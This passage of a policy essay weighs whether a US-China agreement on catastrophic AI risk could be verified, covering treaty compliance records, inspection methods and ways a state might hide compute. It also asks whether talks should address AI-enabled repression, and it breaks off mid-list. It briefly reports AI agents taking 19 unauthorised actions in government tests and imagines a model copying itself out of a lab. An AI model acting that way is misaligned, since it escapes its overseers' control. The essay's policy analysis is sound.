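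The record on biological weapons is harder to judge. The State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If that is right, China broke the Biological Weapons Convention for several years after joining it in 1984. China has filed a declaration every year since 1989 without mentioning such a programme, and it maintains that it has never developed biological weapons. The State Department reports only "concerns" about Chinese toxin research in recent years, whereas it accuses Russia of violating the treaty.

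Of the two treaties, only the chemical one provides for inspections. American officials eventually accepted China's account of its old chemical programme, but they still cannot tell whether it dismantled the biological programme they believe it had. This suggests that inspections helped to settle an accusation that might otherwise have lasted for decades, though it does not prove that they made China behave better.

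American compliance reports are not neutral evidence either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for giving little evidence while the United States was itself leaving arms control agreements.

### The nuclear test moratorium

China stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996, after 45 known explosions, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. It has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States. *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion article in China Daily, presents 30 years without a test as proof of China's restraint and reliability.

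The United States now disputes that record. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for larger ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban treaty. If the accusation is true, the test came about two months after a Chinese spokesman publicly repeated the country's commitment to the treaty (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

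DiNanno alleged that China had hidden the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. According to a 2012 study by the American National Academies of Sciences, such a cavity can make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. An explosion equivalent to 400 tons of TNT would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

The treaty organisation's global network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. It recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, on the day in question, but the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said this data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that was consistent with an explosion but could also have come from an earthquake, so it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

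Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found nothing conclusive in satellite pictures, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. Eleven days after the accusation, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed it.

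China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called the accusation "completely groundless" in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He cited Floyd's earlier statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, and he accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Washington did have a motive, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. But Li's evidence is weaker than he suggested, because the network may miss explosions below 500 tons and so cannot rule out a much smaller one.

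The treaty provides ways to investigate small explosions, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. China and the United States have both helped delay that by not ratifying the treaty. Its inspectors therefore cannot confirm or refute the US accusation against China.

The two governments have since discussed the accusation privately, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). CNN reported in October that the Trump administration had considered reciprocal visits to test sites, and that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making any such proposal. In the same week, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, repeated the accusation at a UN event that several diplomats called confrontational.

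China's promises on catastrophic AI risk resemble this moratorium more than the chemical weapons treaty. Beijing has repeated them often in public, but other governments have no agreed right to check whether it keeps them. If Washington accused a Chinese laboratory of secretly training a forbidden model, the argument would probably go much the same way, and China might be unable to prove its innocence even if it had kept its word.

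## Does a surveillance state make a safety agreement easier or harder to check?

An agreement on catastrophic AI risk would work only if Beijing made its own laboratories comply and other governments could check whether they did. The party-state's control over companies makes compliance easier to enforce but outside checks harder, because officials who can discipline a laboratory can also stop its staff from talking to foreigners.

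### What Beijing can make its laboratories do

Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's system of registering and testing public AI models began as a way to control online information, but officials have since extended it to companion chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and, increasingly, AI agents. Regulators can already use it to hold back a chatbot over its answers about Tiananmen, and they could extend it again to hold back one that helps with nerve agents.

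So far there is little sign of this. At the Shanghai conference in July, people close to the regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance, and few gave any priority to loss of control over AI. China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They rely mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", according to an interview with the Beijing law professor Zhang Linghan that the newsletter ChinAI summarised in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

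In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, AI Safety in China reports. A state-backed tester can therefore look for these problems, but a benchmark does not stop a company from releasing a model that scores badly.

Beijing has other ways to control AI companies:

- **Party cells.** The Party's constitution requires a cell in any workplace with at least three members, including private companies. A cell can pass on orders and report disobedience, but there is no known case of one stopping a dangerous training run.
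- **Data centres.** Officials control land and electricity. In November 2025 Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, a rule meant to reduce dependence on American suppliers.
- **Travel.** People doing strategically important "advanced AI work" at private companies now need official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). In practice this is an exit ban without any review by a court, as The Next Web points out in *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

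The travel limits are meant to keep skilled people and technology in China. In March 2026, for example, the authorities stopped two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while reviewing its sale to Meta, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing later blocked the sale. The government can overrule an AI company, but none of these measures was about catastrophic risk.

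China could also watch its researchers more closely than most democracies could. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on AI research, including monitoring software on employees' computers and automatic screening of their code. An American company's staff might fight such measures in court. Chinese police already combine people's travel, phone and bank records, so monitoring a few thousand engineers would be a small addition.

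But Beijing's control is weaker in two ways. Its agencies lack the specialised staff to evaluate the most advanced models, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* also finds in Washington. And according to Graylin, Chinese companies were still doing most of their frontier training on foreign chips in data centres outside China in July 2026. Beijing can threaten those companies, but only the host country can cut off power to the data centres.

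### Local officials with other priorities

Local governments can also obstruct central orders. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A successful AI laboratory helps with most of these, so a mayor has good reason to protect it from an inspector.

During China's campaign against air pollution, for example, local officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect their factories. In the city of Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors in 2016 to get cleaner readings, and a court later jailed them. Beijing got better results after it sent its own inspection teams, which did not depend on local officials.

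An AI company could cheat in a similar way by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones, each below the size it had to report. If the city government ignored this, China could break an agreement without its leaders knowing. They would therefore have their own reason to want reliable checks, and foreign inspectors might sometimes tell them things that their own officials had hidden.

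Control over companies, however strict, would not help if the leadership itself ordered the violation. The leadership's power over laboratories would then make the violation easier to hide.

### Sakharov's argument

The physicist Andrei Sakharov helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (1975), he called disarmament and international security "inconceivable without an open society", in which people can publish, travel and get information freely.

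Sakharov wanted international teams to inspect weapons, but thought this "presupposes greater social openness". He also thought public opinion had to restrain the use of science. Research could become "exceptionally dangerous" in the hands of officials who worked in secret, and his examples included "systems for imitating intellectual processes", which we would now call AI. He did not want to stop such research, and thought stopping it would be unrealistic.

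Sakharov's argument depends only on whether other people can expose a lie by a country's leaders, not on whether those leaders are honest. American AI companies have tried to keep their staff quiet, but they cannot stop every employee from going to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress.

A Chinese employee has almost none of these routes. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes how the government has crushed independent organisations and imprisoned human rights lawyers since 2012. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned that a planned national internet ID would expand state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can still complain about some things, such as scams and job losses, but they have no independent groups to turn a complaint about a laboratory into public pressure.

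The law adds to the danger. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law beyond state secrets to other documents and data that concern "national security and interests". Since AI is a national priority, an engineer who told a foreigner the size of a training run could be prosecuted. In 2019 the State Council told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations. But those insiders report to the state, which doesn't help if the state is responsible for the violation.

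The best-known warning comes from Wuhan, where Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, told colleagues in a private chat group on 30 December 2019 about patients with a SARS-like illness. Police summoned him four days later and made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. Ai Fen, the head of emergency medicine at his hospital, had shared the test result behind his warning, and her superiors reprimanded her. Li caught the virus and died in February. An official inquiry later found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew Li's reprimand and apologised to his family.

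The reprimands did not keep the outbreak secret, because the city had publicly announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December. But officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and by then doctors had learned that contradicting them was risky. An engineer who saw a model copy itself out of a laboratory might remember what happened to Li and hesitate to report it.

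Soviet history only partly supports Sakharov's argument. Moscow accepted intrusive missile inspections in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to relax censorship and had let Sakharov return from internal exile. That fits his argument, but a much more closed Soviet Union had already agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had held up earlier agreements, and that the two sides got around those objections with satellites, seismographs and spying. Missile silos are visible from space even in a closed society, so much depends on whether dangerous AI work is as easy to see.

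### Checking a government that nobody trusts

Governments that trust each other have less need for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing therefore rejects the common advice to rebuild trust first and cooperate afterwards. Dong points out that Cold War rivals agreed to arms control without trusting each other first.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), sets out six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Each could in principle catch a violation that the others missed.

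China's political system mainly weakens the methods that depend on people. The technical methods need access to buildings and machines, which a closed government can grant without becoming any more open:

| What to check | How | What it needs from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite pictures | Nothing |
| Number of AI chips | Production and sales records, then counts and cameras on site | Access to data centres and chip factories |
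| Power use | Meters at the site | Permission to install them |
| What the chips are doing | Sensors, and rerunning samples of the declared work | Deep access, and technology that is not ready |
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers and interviews | Real protection for staff |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is hiding them. A site of this size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that look odd on such a small building. At a tenth of the size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at a hundredth, the site fits inside a 12-metre container. These limits rest on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

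Counting chips is harder to evade, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a particular company, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. They think about a million may remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. But as China makes more of its own chips, tracking them would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

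Electricity records would be less useful in China than elsewhere because the main grid companies belong to the state under inspection, so inspectors would want their own meters. Even then, power use would show only that chips are busy, not what they are doing. An agreement could restrict the connections between groups of chips so that they can still serve customers but cannot efficiently train a large model together. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would simply require chips to be switched off where inspectors cannot tell what they are doing.

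Even whistleblowing might be possible under surveillance. Baker and colleagues accept that encrypted messages are not enough for someone whose computer or office the state may be watching. They propose that a company regularly send many employees to a building the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not reveal who had talked.

This is ingenious, but it hides only the conversation. If only five people knew about a secret project and inspectors then arrived at its site, the police would have five suspects, all with families in China. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their relatives, but China's travel limits could stop them from leaving. He also suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent abuse by the inspectors, but in China this would put an official in the room with someone who is supposed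 to speak freely.

The number of people needed to build a leading AI model still helps inspectors, because a secret project of that size would be hard to keep quiet, even in China. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But a small, carefully chosen team might keep the secret, and as AI does more of the research, a project will need fewer people who could reveal it.

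### What inspectors would probably miss

Satellites and chip counts work best when a dangerous project needs an enormous amount of computing. How much they would miss therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Suppose China hid a site with 10,000 H100s, and each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. The site would do 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above very different totals:

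| Limit on a training run (operations) | Time the hidden site would need to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | About 3 days |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | About a month |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | About 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help a lot with checking the highest limit but very little with checking the lowest. They would be less useful if a site were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site of up to 100,000 H100s, though they think it would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach even the highest limit in under ten months.

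A government could build a hidden data centre underground, disguise it as a factory, or put it under the sea. The only company that runs commercial underwater data centres is Chinese. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that heat from a working underwater site would usually be undetectable at the surface. But large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had an interruption about every three hours, and a cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed is hard to replace. Teague and colleagues therefore think a hidden site on land is more likely.

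A cheat might not need one big site, because companies are getting better at training a model across many small data centres, each of which could look ordinary.

Better algorithms are the hardest thing to control, because they let a laboratory do more with the same chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips to test its results. But each improvement it found would reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

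These gaps would exist in any country, but an open society makes up for some of them because people talk about what they know. In China, inspectors would have to rely much more on checking the machines, so an agreement with Beijing would be most credible if it limited very large training runs and least credible if it banned a type of research.

The technology for closer checks is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers improve them substantially. Sheehan thinks strong binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes that the two governments compare how they test for dangerous abilities, since a technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. That would be useful, but officials may still decide to take a risk they understand.

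### Would China let inspectors in?

China insists on sovereignty in its texts on AI, and that is hard to reconcile with letting an inspector demand entry to a data centre at short notice.

But a government can use its sovereignty to consent to inspections, as China has for its chemical industry. China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, into some civilian nuclear sites, under an agreement that allows Beijing to choose which ones. Investigators without such rights have learned less. When a World Health Organization team visited Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19, Chinese officials refused to give it the raw data on 174 early patients, one team member said.

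Beijing therefore seems most willing to admit inspectors when a treaty defines their powers and other countries accept the same rules. Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international standard for AI safety tests, modelled on the IAEA and perhaps linked to the UN. According to AI Safety in China, a report presented at a conference organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also called for a UN-centred testing system involving more countries. These are encouraging signs, but testing a model that a company hands over is much less intrusive than searching a building for a hidden one.

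The chemical weapons treaty lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No government has ever used this power, so nobody knows whether China would comply. Opening military data centres to inspectors would be even harder, for the United States as well as China. If an agreement exempted these centres, they would be an obvious place for either country to cheat.

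Beijing could show that it was serious about a safety agreement by exempting people who answer inspectors' questions from its secrecy and espionage laws. Without that exemption, an engineer could commit a crime by answering honestly under an agreement that China had signed.

### American companies need to prove their claims too

Dong argues that the demand for proof should apply to American companies too. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected institutions in April 2026, outsiders had little way of knowing who had assessed it or how. American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging it, and access followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong suspects that terms such as "responsible scaling" now serve as industrial policy by protecting some companies and making export controls look respectable.

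The complaint about proof is fair, because Chinese officials have no more reason to trust an American company's word than American officials have to trust a Chinese company's. Some of the people Graylin met also doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. The suspicion about motives is harder to judge. A company can have a commercial reason to restrict a model that is also dangerous, and Dong partly accepts this by calling the risks genuine.

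Dong's own example also shows an advantage of the more open system. The article begins with 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The public knows about them because a British government institute tested the agents and published the results.

China has a good answer to this, which Dong does not use. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a model and test it without permission. Outsiders can examine these models more freely than the closed ones that American companies sell, but they cannot see how a company trained a model or what it has kept back. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could remove one of the few checks on Chinese AI that do not depend on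 Beijing's consent.

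## Should talks on catastrophic risk cover AI-enabled repression?

Some people who want AI talks to cover repression argue that it makes Beijing more likely to cheat on an agreement. Others argue that AI-enabled repression is itself one of the gravest dangers, so an agreement that ignored it would not achieve its purpose.

ASPI, the Australian think tank that traced Shanghai's city brain, made this case in *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (The Strategist, 2025). It objects that technology companies use "AI safety" to mean things like a chatbot that won't encourage self-harm, and leave out protection from governments. ASPI wants democracies to include human rights and civil liberties in the definition. Its proposals include refusing to buy politically filtered models, protecting researchers who test for hidden censorship, and restricting exports of surveillance technology.

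These are all measures for democracies, and none requires China's agreement. A government could adopt them all and still limit its talks with China to biological weapons and loss of control.

### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

The American economist Bryan Caplan made an older version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In a preview for Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones had not lasted long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system within a few years of Mao's death. Caplan feared that technology could prevent such changes, for instance by extending a dictator's life.

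In another post, for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He admitted that this involved guesswork. Spread evenly, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would give diplomats little reason to hurry. Anyone who wants current AI talks to cover the subject therefore has to show that AI concentrates the danger in the coming years.

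The usual explanation of how it might do so starts with a ruler's dependence on other people to watch, arrest and shoot. Regimes have fallen when those people refused. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted a KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. But refusal has to spread to stop a crackdown. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the leadership imprisoned him and found other commanders.

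AI could replace the censors and soldiers who carry out repression, one job at a time. A language model would report a joke that a tired censor might let through, and an armed drone would fire when a conscript might refuse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, ahead of democracies that misuse AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies like his own. He wants democracies to ban AI mass surveillance and propaganda at home first, then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He thinks some of these uses should count as crimes against humanity.

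A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an irreversible harm caused by misuse of AI, so it belongs among the catastrophic risks as much as an engineered epidemic does. The case that this danger is near is weaker. The campaign in Xinjiang still depended on huge numbers of officials. Slower police hiring suggests that AI saves the police some of the work of watching people, but there is no comparable evidence from China that it is replacing soldiers.

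*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes Amodei's reasoning, on different grounds. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI, and the essay calls this a strange reason for an American company to help build weapons. That is a fair objection to an arms race, but permanent tyranny over 1.4 billion people would still be a catastrophe, even if it were confined to China.

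Amodei also has money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he called for the industry to slow down. He wants Washington to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Beijing dismissed his September plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). His commercial interest is a better reason to be careful about his remedies than to reject his account of how AI could entrench a dictatorship, which others can check for themselves.

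Amodei applies different tests to allies and to Beijing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, he proposed a coalition of democracies whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression. For China, he has moved towards a narrower bargain. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he thought an agreement on biological weapons might be possible because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and he named verifying compliance as the difficulty. His summary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds that the United States should keep its export controls but does not make human rights a condition.

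### The case for keeping repression out

Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, listed in People's Daily four "red lines" that Beijing will not discuss: Taiwan, "democracy and human rights", China's path and system, and its right to development. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rights advocate blasts China’s ‘red lines’ warning ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) quotes the article. A clause about police cameras would cross at least two of these lines. Non-interference in other countries' internal affairs has also been a principle of Chinese foreign policy since the 1950s, and Beijing applies it to criticism as well as to force.

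China has also broken off useful talks over its red lines before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. Taiwan probably matters more to Beijing than criticism of its police does, so China may be less likely to suspend talks over repression. But given these cases, it is hard to assume that a shared interest in safety would keep Chinese officials in the talks.

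The United States and China share some common ground on AI risks, which adding repression to the talks could endanger. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy, the category closest to surveillance. The result is only a rough guide, because the researchers graded the overlap by judgement and collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. They also cite a Cold War precedent, in which Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while disagreeing about almost everything else.

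The existing talks are fragile even without human rights on the agenda. Beijing announced the US-China dialogue on AI as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, but Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, expected no treaty from the September session but thought it foolish not to try talking about loss of control. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to Amodei, similarly argues that if the dangers are as large as he believes, such a coalition cannot contain them alone, and rivals need ways to check one another that work when trust is low.

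People in Xinjiang would face these dangers too. An engineered virus would spread easily in a crowded prison, where inmates can't keep their distance or choose a doctor. If insisting on a rights clause ended the talks, Uyghurs would lose the protection the talks could offer and still not have the clause.

The case for adding a rights clause depends heavily on how Beijing would react. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a narrow agreement has a 30 per cent chance of success and that adding the clause cuts this to 10 per cent. The combined agreement would then have to be worth three times as much as the narrow one to justify the lower odds, so the clause alone would have to be worth twice as much as the protection from catastrophe. If Beijing would honour the clause only half the time, it would have to be worth four times as much as that protection. This is why the two sides argue so much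 about whether raising human rights would wreck the talks.

### What Uyghur and other rights groups ask for

Rebiya Kadeer, a prominent Uyghur exile, told Radio Free Asia that raising human rights would give Trump "the upper hand" in negotiations and help him on other matters, and that staying silent would weaken his position. She sees Beijing's warning as a sign of fear because she considers Xinjiang "China's greatest vulnerability".

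Staying silent about human rights has not helped Uyghurs much so far. Official statements after the May summit did not mention human rights, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026). Days earlier, both houses of Congress had urged Trump to seek the release of six detainees, including Gulshan Abbas, whose sister Rushan is a Uyghur activist in the United States. The meetings brought no immediate progress. Quiet diplomacy can take longer than a few weeks, so one summit doesn't refute it, but the summit doesn't support Kadeer's stronger claim that speaking up would help with other issues either.

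The World Uyghur Congress, an umbrella organisation for Uyghur exiles, co-organised a forum in Berlin in June. In their declaration, participants warned that China's development and export of surveillance and AI technology threatened civil liberties worldwide, and that Uyghur rights "must not fade from public consciousness". They asked democracies to "form a united front" and called for sanctions on Chinese officials (International Uyghur Forum (2026)). The Congress had already drawn attention to OpenAI's report on attempts to design systems to monitor Uyghurs, according to The Tribune's *China's tech tyranny unveiled*.

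Chinese Human Rights Defenders, the Uyghur Human Rights Project and 28 other organisations wrote to Xi before his September visit. In *An Open Letter to Chinese Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping* (2026), they asked him to release named prisoners, repeal or amend the Ethnic Unity Law and stop the harassment of activists abroad, but they did not mention AI.

In these statements, the groups ask governments that meet Xi to name the prisoners and press for their release. They neither oppose talks on catastrophic AI risk nor ask governments to make such talks conditional on human rights. Their requests are compatible with a narrow AI agreement, provided governments act on them.

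Events in September suggest that talks on catastrophic risk can cover AI-enabled repression. On 10 September the State Department reaffirmed its finding of genocide in Xinjiang, according to IANS's *Uyghur group calls on Trump to raise issue of human rights abuses* (2026). Xi still came to Washington two weeks later, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Beijing therefore tolerated an accusation of genocide made outside the AI talks, but it might still refuse much milder wording in an AI agreement, because it would have to sign the agreement.

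### Four ways to handle both subjects

| Option | Closest precedent | What Beijing would have to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow treaty, with rights pursued elsewhere | INF Treaty, 1987 | Limits and checks on dangerous AI | Governments may stop pressing on rights |
| Parallel tracks | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Promises on rights that others can quote | Needs something to trade, and citizens free to monitor |
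| Conditions | Jackson-Vanik amendment, 1975 | Changes at home in return for a benefit | The threat must be believable |
| Safeguards in the safety deal | No close precedent | Limits on how the deal's data and technology are used | Frees nobody |

The Reagan administration negotiated a narrow arms treaty with the Soviet Union while openly pressing it on human rights. It raised political prisoners and emigration with Soviet leaders at the same summits where it discussed missiles, but the INF Treaty contained nothing on human rights. The same approach would let Beijing sign an AI safety agreement without conceding that other countries have a say in its policing. It depends on Beijing's negotiating partner being willing to keep raising repression when Beijing would rather not discuss it.

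#### Helsinki

Thirty-five countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every state in Europe, signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. They had negotiated security, economic and humanitarian questions in separate "baskets". The Soviet Union wanted Europe's post-war borders accepted, and in exchange Western governments got promises on human rights, family reunions and the flow of information. The text was not a treaty, and one of its principles ruled out intervention in internal affairs, so Soviet leaders thought they had risked little at home.

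Their citizens took the promises more seriously. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents launched a similar effort, Charter 77. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov within a year and had crushed the Moscow group by 1982. The longer diplomatic process achieved more. At a follow-up conference in Vienna that ended in January 1989, Western governments used Moscow's interest in new talks on conventional forces to press for much more detailed commitments on emigration and religion, which Moscow accepted.

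Historians disagree about how much the Helsinki promises contributed to the fall of communism. Daniel Thomas argues that they gave dissidents and reformers a standard that weakened the regimes from within. Stephen Kotkin puts more weight on bankrupt economies and the failures of the ruling elites, and notes that the organised opposition was small outside Poland.

Repeating this with China would be difficult. Beijing would need to want something as much as Moscow wanted its borders recognised, and Washington is reluctant to trade the obvious candidates, advanced chips and concessions on Taiwan. Independent monitors would also face great danger. In 2008, Chinese intellectuals published Charter 08, modelled on the Czechoslovak charter, and a court sentenced one of its drafters, Liu Xiaobo, to 11 years in prison. The European Union has held a separate human rights dialogue with China since 1995,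 but without a parallel bargain that would give Beijing a reason to make concessions.

#### Jackson-Vanik

The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of an American trade law that President Ford signed in January 1975, denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The president could waive it. Its main target was the Soviet Union, which was preventing many Jews from leaving. Within days, Moscow abandoned its trade agreement with the United States because of the amendment and a new limit on American loans.

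Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union probably depended more on the general state of relations than on the amendment. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973, 21,000 in 1974 and 13,000 in 1975, a fall that began before the amendment became law. Emigration reached a new peak of about 51,000 in 1979, while the amendment was in force, then collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. These figures don't fit well with the accounts given by either the amendment's critics or its defenders. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, blamed the amendment for the fall and believed quiet diplomacy had worked better. Its defenders credit it with keeping up pressure until Gorbachev let people go in large numbers.

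Washington later tried a similar condition on China. In 1993 President Clinton made the next renewal of China's normal trade status depend on progress on human rights. In 1994 he accepted that China had not met all his conditions, but he renewed the status anyway and ended its link to human rights. American companies wanted the trade, and Beijing had good reason to think Clinton would give way.

A condition works only if the other side believes you would rather lose the deal than drop the demand. China would find that even harder to believe in talks on catastrophic AI risk, because Washington would be threatening to leave its own population unprotected. A threat to withhold trade or chips would be more plausible, but others want to use that pressure for safety. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second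 place, so the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If Washington gives up that threat in exchange for a slowdown, it can't also use it to get prisoners freed.

### Keeping a safety deal from helping the police

Security cooperation with China has harmed Uyghurs before. In 2002, while seeking Chinese support for its campaign against terrorism, the United States designated the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, an obscure Uyghur militant group, as a terrorist organisation. China cited the designation for years as foreign support for its account of Xinjiang. In 2020 the United States removed the group from one of its terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. Interpol also circulated a Chinese request to arrest Dolkun Isa, a leader of the World Uyghur Congress, and did not delete it until 2018.

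An AI agreement could repeat these mistakes. Chinese texts already call for joint action against misuse of AI by "terrorists" and "extreme forces". If the two governments exchanged lists of suspected misusers, Chinese police could include exiled activists. Monitoring is another worry. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that efforts to reduce other global risks could open new routes to totalitarianism. Caplan also feared that world government could turn out worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent (Econlib).

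Four rules would reduce the danger:

- Inspectors count chips and measure how much computing they do, but do not read what users type.
- Incident reports describe what a model did and leave out users' names.
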